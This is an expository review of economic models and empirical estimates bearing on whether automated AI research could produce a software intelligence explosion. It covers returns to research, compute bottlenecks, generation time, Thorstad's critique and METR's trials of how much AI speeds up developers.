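The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. If C is fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because better software raises the growth rate, and slows when r is below 1.

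*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates diminishing returns with a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two AIs then need three months and the four AIs need four and a half, so progress keeps slowing. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. The two AIs need a month and a half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, and infinitely many doublings fit within eight months of the start. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but only in the first does the difficulty grow faster than the number of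 AIs.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | First five doublings, in days | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240, 480 | never |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | never |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | never |
| 1.5 | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 145 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | 81 days |

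Progress that eventually slows can still be fast at first. With r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as good in the first ten months. For the same r, a lower λ means that progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. With r = 3 and λ = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, instead of 63%.

The model describes more labour and does not directly cover smarter AI, which is why *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion. The infinite values also depend on assuming that returns follow a power of A. The same essay gives an alternative in which each AI's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AIs. Growth then overtakes every exponential but does not reach infinity on a finite date. Toby Ord, who wrote the essay, also argues that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the time for one pass around the loop shrinks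 towards zero.

### Hall's numbers in the standard model

Hall never combined his coefficient with his 30,000 copies, but the calculation needs only his own numbers. Each human equivalent adds 0.00002 a year to the growth rate of software. Suppose that this stays true however many there are and however good the software becomes, so that λ = 1 and β = 0. With hardware fixed, the number of human equivalents, N, then follows

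dN/dt = 0.00002 × N²

and, starting from 30,000,

N(t) = 30,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6t).

The first doubling of N takes ten months, the second five, and the third two and a half. N becomes infinite after 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 years. If hardware also improves at Hall's rate of 0.6, the equation becomes dN/dt = 0.6N + 0.00002 × N², and N becomes infinite after ln 2 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 years, which is also the time hardware takes to double under his version of Moore's law.

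Nobody should believe these dates, since they leave out diminishing returns completely. To get a constant rate, Hall needed diminishing returns of a particular strength, and the model gives that strength. Let computing power grow at a rate h and software at a rate s, so that research labour grows at h + s. More labour pushes the growth rate of software up in proportion to λ(h + s), and harder problems push it down in proportion to βs. The two balance when

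s = rh ÷ (1 − r)

which makes the total growth rate of the AI workforce

h + s = h ÷ (1 − r).

Hall had h = 0.6 and a total of 1.2, so his doubled Moore's law is the case r = 0.5. The next table gives the long-run growth rate for other values of r, with the yearly multiple in brackets. The last column uses the more recent estimate that computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year.

| r | Hall's hardware, h = 0.6 | Recent hardware, h = 0.26 |
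|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 (2.4-fold) | 0.37 (1.4-fold) |
| 0.5 | 1.2 (3.3-fold) | 0.52 (1.7-fold) |
| 0.7 | 2.0 (7.4-fold) | 0.87 (2.4-fold) |
| 0.9 | 6.0 (400-fold) | 2.6 (13-fold) |
| 1 or more | keeps rising | keeps rising |

So 1.2 is an upper bound only if r is at most 0.5, and Hall gave no argument for that. With hardware improving at the slower recent rate, his figure corresponds to r = 0.78. The table also shows why forecasters disagree so much. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 is a modest change in how fast research gets harder, but with Hall's hardware it multiplies the long-run growth rate by five. An AI workforce might take years to approach these rates, and if it started above them, it would slow down towards them.

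### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated. If software and research labour have both grown at steady rates for some time, the two effects must have balanced, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

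Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, in data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |

The image-recognition estimate is the most relevant in this list to modern AI. Epoch AI compared the falling cost of training image classifiers between 2012 and 2022 with the growing number of researchers in the field. The estimate's 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best case in the table is consistent with self-improvement fizzling out.

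The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Eth and Davidson advised special caution with this estimate. The estimate for chips is consistent with the study by Bloom and colleagues, in which density doubled 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, giving an r of about 5. Chips are economists' favourite example of ideas getting harder to find, but their returns to research are unusually good by this measure.

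Eth and Davidson then adjusted the range by judgement. They raised it because better training methods combine with improvements made after training, and because measures of efficiency miss entirely new abilities. They thought each of these might double r, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for the case of fixed hardware, because researchers in all these fields had growing computing power for experiments, and because some methods can be discovered only at a new scale.

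That last range includes both Hall's steady growth and, at the other end, an explosion that would reach infinity in just over three months if the first doubling took 30 days. The result depends as much on the adjustments, which are guesses, as on the measurements.

Measuring r for AI software is difficult because it requires a count of the people who improved the software, and a count of laboratory staff leaves out academics and people in other fields who contribute ideas. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used growth rates of 1.1 for software and 0.85 for laboratory staff, which give r = 1.3. Counting computing power as an input to research cuts r about threefold, to below 1. They proposed experiments that would settle some of these questions, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

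All these estimates are also based on human researchers, and λ may be different for copies of an AI. In the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to sceptics by Davidson and a co-author, the co-author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. The co-author argued that the copies would start with the same ideas, but people can retrain, and a company that hires instead of copying has to take weaker and weaker candidates as it grows. A critic accepted this for the first few copies but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all her blind spots.

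Both effects are plausible. If groupthink halved λ and left β unchanged, it would halve r, which is enough to bring most of the estimates that are above 1 below 1.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single quantity A with two.

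Efficiency is how much research work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do, and people have to do the rest. The human staff and computing power are both fixed, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61.

Efficiency alone can't produce an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. However cheap AI becomes, total research output can't exceed the output of the human staff working alone multiplied by

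1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. With σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths of them.

Greater capability alone does not overcome diminishing returns. If an AI learns to do new tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, it has to spread the same amount of work over more tasks. Total output is then limited to what people and the existing AI workforce could do together, and a workforce of fixed size still runs into diminishing returns.

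So there are two values of r, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research staff

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research staff)

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of software progress to get a growth rate of 0.92, and put the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are the ratio of these rates, 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07, which is barely above the threshold.

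The second requires a measure of the share of research that AI can do, which is not recorded directly. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year, and an earlier analysis attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that people still had to do. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

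He then varied all the inputs at random within the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws, capability alone in 37% and efficiency alone in 7%. He warns that the 49% is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the evidence, not a probability. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, while one occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

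The estimate of efficiency returns depends heavily on the growth rate used for efficiency. Patel and Han's experiments with small language models implied a growth rate of 0.45, which would make the returns about 0.5. The sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models would make them 2.1. Both figures concern the cost of training a model. The cost of running one is more relevant, but estimates of it are no firmer.

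The capability figure is less reliable than it looks, because it assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. Length is a reasonable guide to difficulty for a programming job with a clear goal, but a poor one for choosing a research question, which may take a person five minutes and depend on ten years of experience. If such tasks resist automation, the share of research tasks that only humans can do will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

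Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which makes an explosion look too likely. Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The model counts AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as cheaper AI, and it never lets AI take over the last human tasks. Full automation would remove the capability condition but not the efficiency condition, which is the one in doubt.

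### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks that the debate starts from growth assumptions nobody has justified. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. As an example of how badly such extrapolations can fail, he cites world population, which grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026.

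Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting recursive self-improvement. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. AI systems may be better researchers than people, but they would face the same problem. He adds that a single bottleneck or physical limit can hold up the whole process.

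Thorstad is especially effective against arguments that rest on a single favourable moment in a field's history. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. He pointed out that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person, only slightly less intelligent, could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

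Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is less convincing. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves is the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumed that a constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, and so concluded that recalcitrance falls as machines improve. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, since chip research grew 18-fold. He concludes that recalcitrance rose for hardware, and that Bostrom's model would then not give even exponential growth.

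But the 18-fold rise is in the effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of improvement. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors to a chip as a doubling in 1971. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, and Bostrom's equation still gives faster-than-exponential growth.

Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

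The problem with this argument is that it measures progress in chess ratings. A fixed gap in rating points always means the same odds of winning, so when a rating rises at a constant rate, the odds multiply. Better software also adds to what hardware provides. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Under the usual formula, a gap of 500 points means odds of roughly 18 to 1.

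A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a more general reply. The commenter argued that the strongest arguments for an explosion don't need a measure of intelligence. They require only that the price of a researcher's work fall fast enough for research output to grow faster than research gets harder. Progress then speeds up even though every doubling is harder than the last. This is the condition r > 1. The reply weakens Thorstad's case, because examples of diminishing returns, however many, show only that β is above zero, but it doesn't answer his question about what all the extra labour would achieve.

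Other readers asked why growth had to be "sustained" when a few days of it might be enough to leave people behind. The reply was that a short burst would resemble world population since 1800, which grew impressively without marking a break in history. One of the readers answered that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents, whatever happens afterwards. *Rebooting the Singularity* makes a similar argument, separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that it considers much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

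Thorstad is hardest to answer on how long a favourable r can last. His complaint about Turing applies to every estimate in this field, because each covers a limited period of progress by people, and an explosion would have to pass through many doublings that nobody has observed. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, since no software can get unlimited work out of a fixed set of chips. But they see no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability, because people differ widely in ability and AI uses much more computing in training than a human brain does in growing up.

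Suppose r is 1.5 for ten doublings and then drops below 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, all ten take about 131 days. Thorstad would be right that the acceleration was temporary, but by its end the same chips would be doing a thousand times as much research.

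## Computing power, experiments and the length of each cycle

Hall assumes that his 30,000 copies spend all their rented computing power on thinking, and most models of diminishing returns assume the same. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A change to a training method may look sensible and still make the model worse, and often the only way to find out is to train a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

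Suppose a laboratory has 288,000 chips for experiments, which is 40% of the chips in the worked example for 2026. If it employs 1,000 human researchers, each has 288 chips on average. If it runs a million AI researchers instead, each has 0.288 of a chip. If an experiment needs 288 chips for a day, each human could run one every day, but each AI researcher could run one only every 1,000 days.

Hall had warned that the slowest component sets the pace, but he was thinking of processors, memory and disks, and did not apply the warning to his copies' experiments. In his scenario, research labour grows at a rate of 1.2 a year and raw computing power at 0.6. After ten years, the copies have 160,000 times as much labour but only 400 times as much computing power for experiments.

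### Combining labour and computing power

How much this imbalance matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on computing and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). Research effort F replaces labour in the standard model, so the growth rate of software is proportional to F^λ × A^(−β).

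Suppose computing (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour rises 100-fold while computing stays fixed. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, for example, F = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98. The first column of results is the same as for any two equally weighted inputs. The other columns show the effect of even more labour and of a greater weight on computing.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | 100 times the labour, computing weighted two-thirds |
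|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 16 |

At σ = 0.5, the first 100-fold increase in labour nearly doubles research effort and the next 100-fold increase adds 1%.

The weight of two-thirds has some basis in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending, expressed as a fraction, equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1% more of that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which leaves two-thirds for everything else, mostly computing.

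The conditions for an explosion with fixed hardware also change. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as it does without experiments. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so r must be above 2 with equal weights and above 3 if computing has a weight of two-thirds. That is why counting computing as an input cut the estimate of r so sharply in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If σ is below 1, no number of AI researchers can cause an explosion unless improvements get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that exception fairly implausible, because it would also allow a fixed staff of human researchers to set off an explosion.

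In the most restrictive case, software progress depends on computing power alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model of this kind. Such a model rules out an explosion driven only by software. If computing power for experiments grows at a rate h, software growth settles at a rate of r × h, however many researchers there are. With Hall's h of 0.6 and r = 1, software also improves at 0.6, and the two rates add up to his total of 1.2. A shortage of experiments would therefore explain why his growth rate stays constant while the number of researchers grows 160,000-fold, although he never gave this reason.

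### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that the companies chose the cheapest combination of staff and computing for the research they wanted to do. In that case

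ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + a constant

where w is the wage and c is the price of computing. The slope of the line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

The baseline estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased their computing per employee by more than the fall in price, as buyers do when one input is a good substitute for another.

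Whitfill and Wu suspected that this version overlooked the size of experiments. As the best models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, because a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one. In their other version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, which depends on research computing divided by the computing used for training. The estimate then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

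An example with invented numbers shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much computing per employee. That implies σ = 2.6. But suppose its largest training runs have meanwhile become ten times as big. A full-size experiment now costs five times as much relative to wages, and the company can run 40% fewer of them per employee, which implies σ = 0.3. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers need full-size experiments, and that can't be determined from the company's accounts.

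The data can't settle it either. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing most of the companies used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true one had stayed constant, but it may have changed a lot. The assumption is especially damaging to the frontier version because it fixes the number of full-size experiments at the same value for every company and year, so experiments per employee vary only with the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The newer finding that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing also fits poorly with the ratio, although the two figures may define research differently.

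The other data are also rough. The staff counts include people in operations and product teams. The wages come partly from financial statements and partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and the computing prices depend on guesses about which chips each company rented. The largest training runs grew steadily over the whole period, so their effect is hard to separate from that of prices.

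Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods. With DeepMind alone, for which they had the best wage data, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they were 1.49 and −0.77. A different calculation of computing prices reduced the baseline estimate to 0.89, which would make labour and computing weak complements. In theory, any value below 1 puts a ceiling on how far extra labour can raise research effort. In practice, if labour and computing have equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300 times the starting effort, and 100 times the labour still produces about seven times the effort.

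### Estimates since 2025

Nobody has since produced a better measurement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the teams' progress. The experiment would cost less with AI labour than with people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

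The value of 0.61 in Tadepalli's model comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based largely on how easily capital replaces labour across the economy. Tadepalli allowed values from 0 to 0.83. His σ describes how research tasks combine, not how labour combines with computing for experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against applying estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from the rest of the economy to AI research. These estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If research labour and computing power are weighted equally, that range would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed, however many superintelligent researchers there were. The estimate for American manufacturing would give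 a limit of about six times. But economists typically see the ratio of labour to capital change by about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. Their data also cover companies that hired more workers, while AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous.

Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, because businesses need time to reorganise around whichever input has become abundant. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. Their speed of thought would help if the obstacle is working out a better way to do research, but less if they need to run experiments to reorganise.

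The ceilings also depend on the assumption that labour and computing are equally scarce today. If a laboratory instead starts with ten units of computing and one of labour, unlimited labour could increase its research effort 11-fold at σ = 0.5, rather than twofold. Laboratories may well be in this position, since their computing has grown much faster than their staff.

Forethought chose a σ between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times the present speed, and shortages of computing would have little effect until research labour had grown perhaps 1,000-fold or more. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training computing 100,000-fold in less than a year without additional hardware. It chose the lower end of the range for σ mainly because it judged a ceiling much below 30 times the present speed implausible. That judgement draws on conversations with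 AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, so it is informed opinion rather than evidence of what would happen.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The strict bottleneck applies only if researchers need experiments close to full size. If smaller experiments are enough, better algorithms loosen the limit, because an algorithm that halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability lets the same chips train twice as many such models. The number of experiments Hall's copies could run would then grow as fast as their labour, at 1.2 a year.

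Eth and Davidson, in their report for Forethought, point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They also expect AIs doing research to waste fewer experiments. An AI with plenty of time to think could check every design for bugs before running it, watch the results as they arrived, and stop each run once it had the answer. It could also focus on improving the instructions, tools and other software around an existing model, which take much less computing power to test than a new model.

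OpenAI's prediction is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only that researchers can forecast how well a particular training method will work at a larger size. They also need to know which of two methods will work better at that size, and the better one may barely stand out in a small test. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew as the target became harder, so a laboratory limited to small models would have undervalued one of the most important inventions in the field.

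Even reliable extrapolation may give only a one-time boost. Whitfill and Wu include it as a multiplier in their frontier version. If runs a thousandth of full size give good enough results, a laboratory can carry out 1,000 times as many experiments. But if the multiplier then stays at 1,000, it changes neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To continue avoiding the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a full run.

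Forethought makes a better argument from history. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell considerably. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, provided that the measured progress came from research. If much of it came from methods that save more computing as models grow, the growth of training runs may have made progress look steady while the number of experiments fell.

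Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key question for the whole debate is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. In a survey for Epoch AI, Ho calls the argument for a bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and says automated researchers might find a way around the bottleneck.

Laboratories also have to divide their chips between AI researchers and experiments, because a chip running an AI researcher can't at the same time test what the researcher proposes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the 100-fold growth could mostly reflect how small it was at the start.

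### Generation time

Even a laboratory with unlimited chips has to wait for each improved AI to be finished before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He uses it to separate two kinds of explosive growth that the usual equations treat as one.

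In the simple equation dA/dt = k × A^p, growth faster than exponential always comes with a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinitely high. Ord's simplest example of the first without the second is

dA/dt = k × A × log A

Here A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes more as the others' discoveries spread, in proportion to log A. The growth rate of A, k × log A, keeps rising, but log A itself grows only exponentially, so A is finite at every date. If log A doubles every year, ten researchers become 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four.

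On its own, this example matters little, because slight duplication or slightly harder problems would spoil it. Growth without an asymptote becomes much more likely once the model includes generation time, the time taken to build each new system. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² a year, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If instead each new system takes a year to build and adds A² all at once, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of systems can appear before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

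An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many passes around the loop in a finite time. If the first pass takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of ever-faster computers, all of them fit into two years. If the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even though the passes become arbitrarily short. The size of the gain from each pass matters surprisingly little. Adding 1 to A each time makes A infinite by the end of two years on the first schedule, but on the second A remains finite at every date, even if each gain dwarfs all previous gains.

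A shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that growth is approaching an asymptote either, since it can come from larger gains per pass instead of shorter passes. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which rises faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Someone used to the standard equation might mistake this for the approach to an asymptote.

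### Steps that resist shortening

The improvement loops in AI development vary widely in length. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better pretraining run, the long stage in which a model learns most of its abilities, takes months. A replacement for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, might take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly because each changes only a small part of the system, as when an AI rewrites its scaffold but leaves the model unchanged.

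Training runs are hard to shorten on a fixed set of chips, because a run half as long does half as much arithmetic. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can compensate. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make its runs three times shorter and still give the next model ten times as much effective computing power. They also regard the present length of runs as a commercial choice, which laboratories would change if a model were likely to be out of date by the time it was finished.

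Suppose each generation of AI makes training three times as efficient, and a laboratory divides the gain equally between shorter runs and better models. Each run then takes 58% as long as the one before. If the first run takes 90 days, the next four take about 52, 30, 17 and 10 days, and the total stays below 213 days however many runs follow. But if each generation also needs two weeks of testing that nobody can shorten, there can be at most 26 generations a year.

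Physical tests are the clearest example of such a minimum. A laboratory can't measure how a new chip performs until a factory has made one, and faster thinking does not speed up the chemical processes used to make it. Robots also have to try things in the physical world in real time. Experiments on computers are more flexible, but a laboratory with a fixed number of chips still has to choose between running a few experiments quickly and running many slowly.

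A minimum generation time puts the fastest figures from the standard model in doubt. With r = 3 and a first doubling of 30 days, software soon doubles every five days. If every improvement required a 60-day training run, each new model would have to be 2^12, or about 4,000, times as good as the last to keep up that pace. Some improvements don't require a full training run, such as a more efficient way to run the existing model or a short round of further training. The pace then depends on how much progress those improvements allow before the laboratory needs a new model.

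Ord thinks a gradual shift from one exponential to a faster one is plausible. Progress starts at the pace of human research, then speeds up as AI takes over more of the work and shortens each cycle. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, and if each still multiplies capability by about the same factor, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until capability approaches whatever limit the technology has. On this path, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. But even without changing the shape of the curve, AI that made every stage of research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress at the human pace each year.

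## How much AI speeds up human researchers

Hall inferred that automatic programming must be hard because, as of 2009, programming assistants had not made programmers drastically more productive. That inference was reasonable at the time, but AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, so the output of their staff is evidence of how much of a programmer's job a machine can do. There is much less evidence about how well AI can design the concepts behind a large system, which Hall thought was the hard part.

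How much AI speeds up researchers also affects Hall's figure of 30,000 copies. In his scenario, people do all the research until they resign, but real researchers have AI assistants long before AI could replace them. If assistants already made each researcher 2.5 times as productive, replacing 30,000 people would take 75,000 copies, each as good as one unaided person. The handover would then change less than in Hall's scenario, because some of the acceleration would have come before it.

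### Researcher uplift and research speed-up

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, and research speed-up is the factor by which AI increases the overall pace of AI progress. An AI that doubles each researcher's output will not usually double the pace of progress, because progress also needs computing power.

To convert one into the other, Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

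speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

If computing stays the same, an uplift of 2 speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55 = 1.46, and doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents are informed guesses, and the rule assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing.

Kwa defines uplift as equivalent to every researcher doing everything faster, so an uplift of 2 means each researcher does two days' work in one day. Doubling the number of researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

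### Randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to randomise when they may use it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

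The tools have improved so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), which makes them 1.22 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

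METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being assigned to do them without AI would be so painful.

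A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold the few tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the fifth task, the trial will show no saving.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI than without it, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR thought developers had probably become faster since early 2025, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

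One remedy is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

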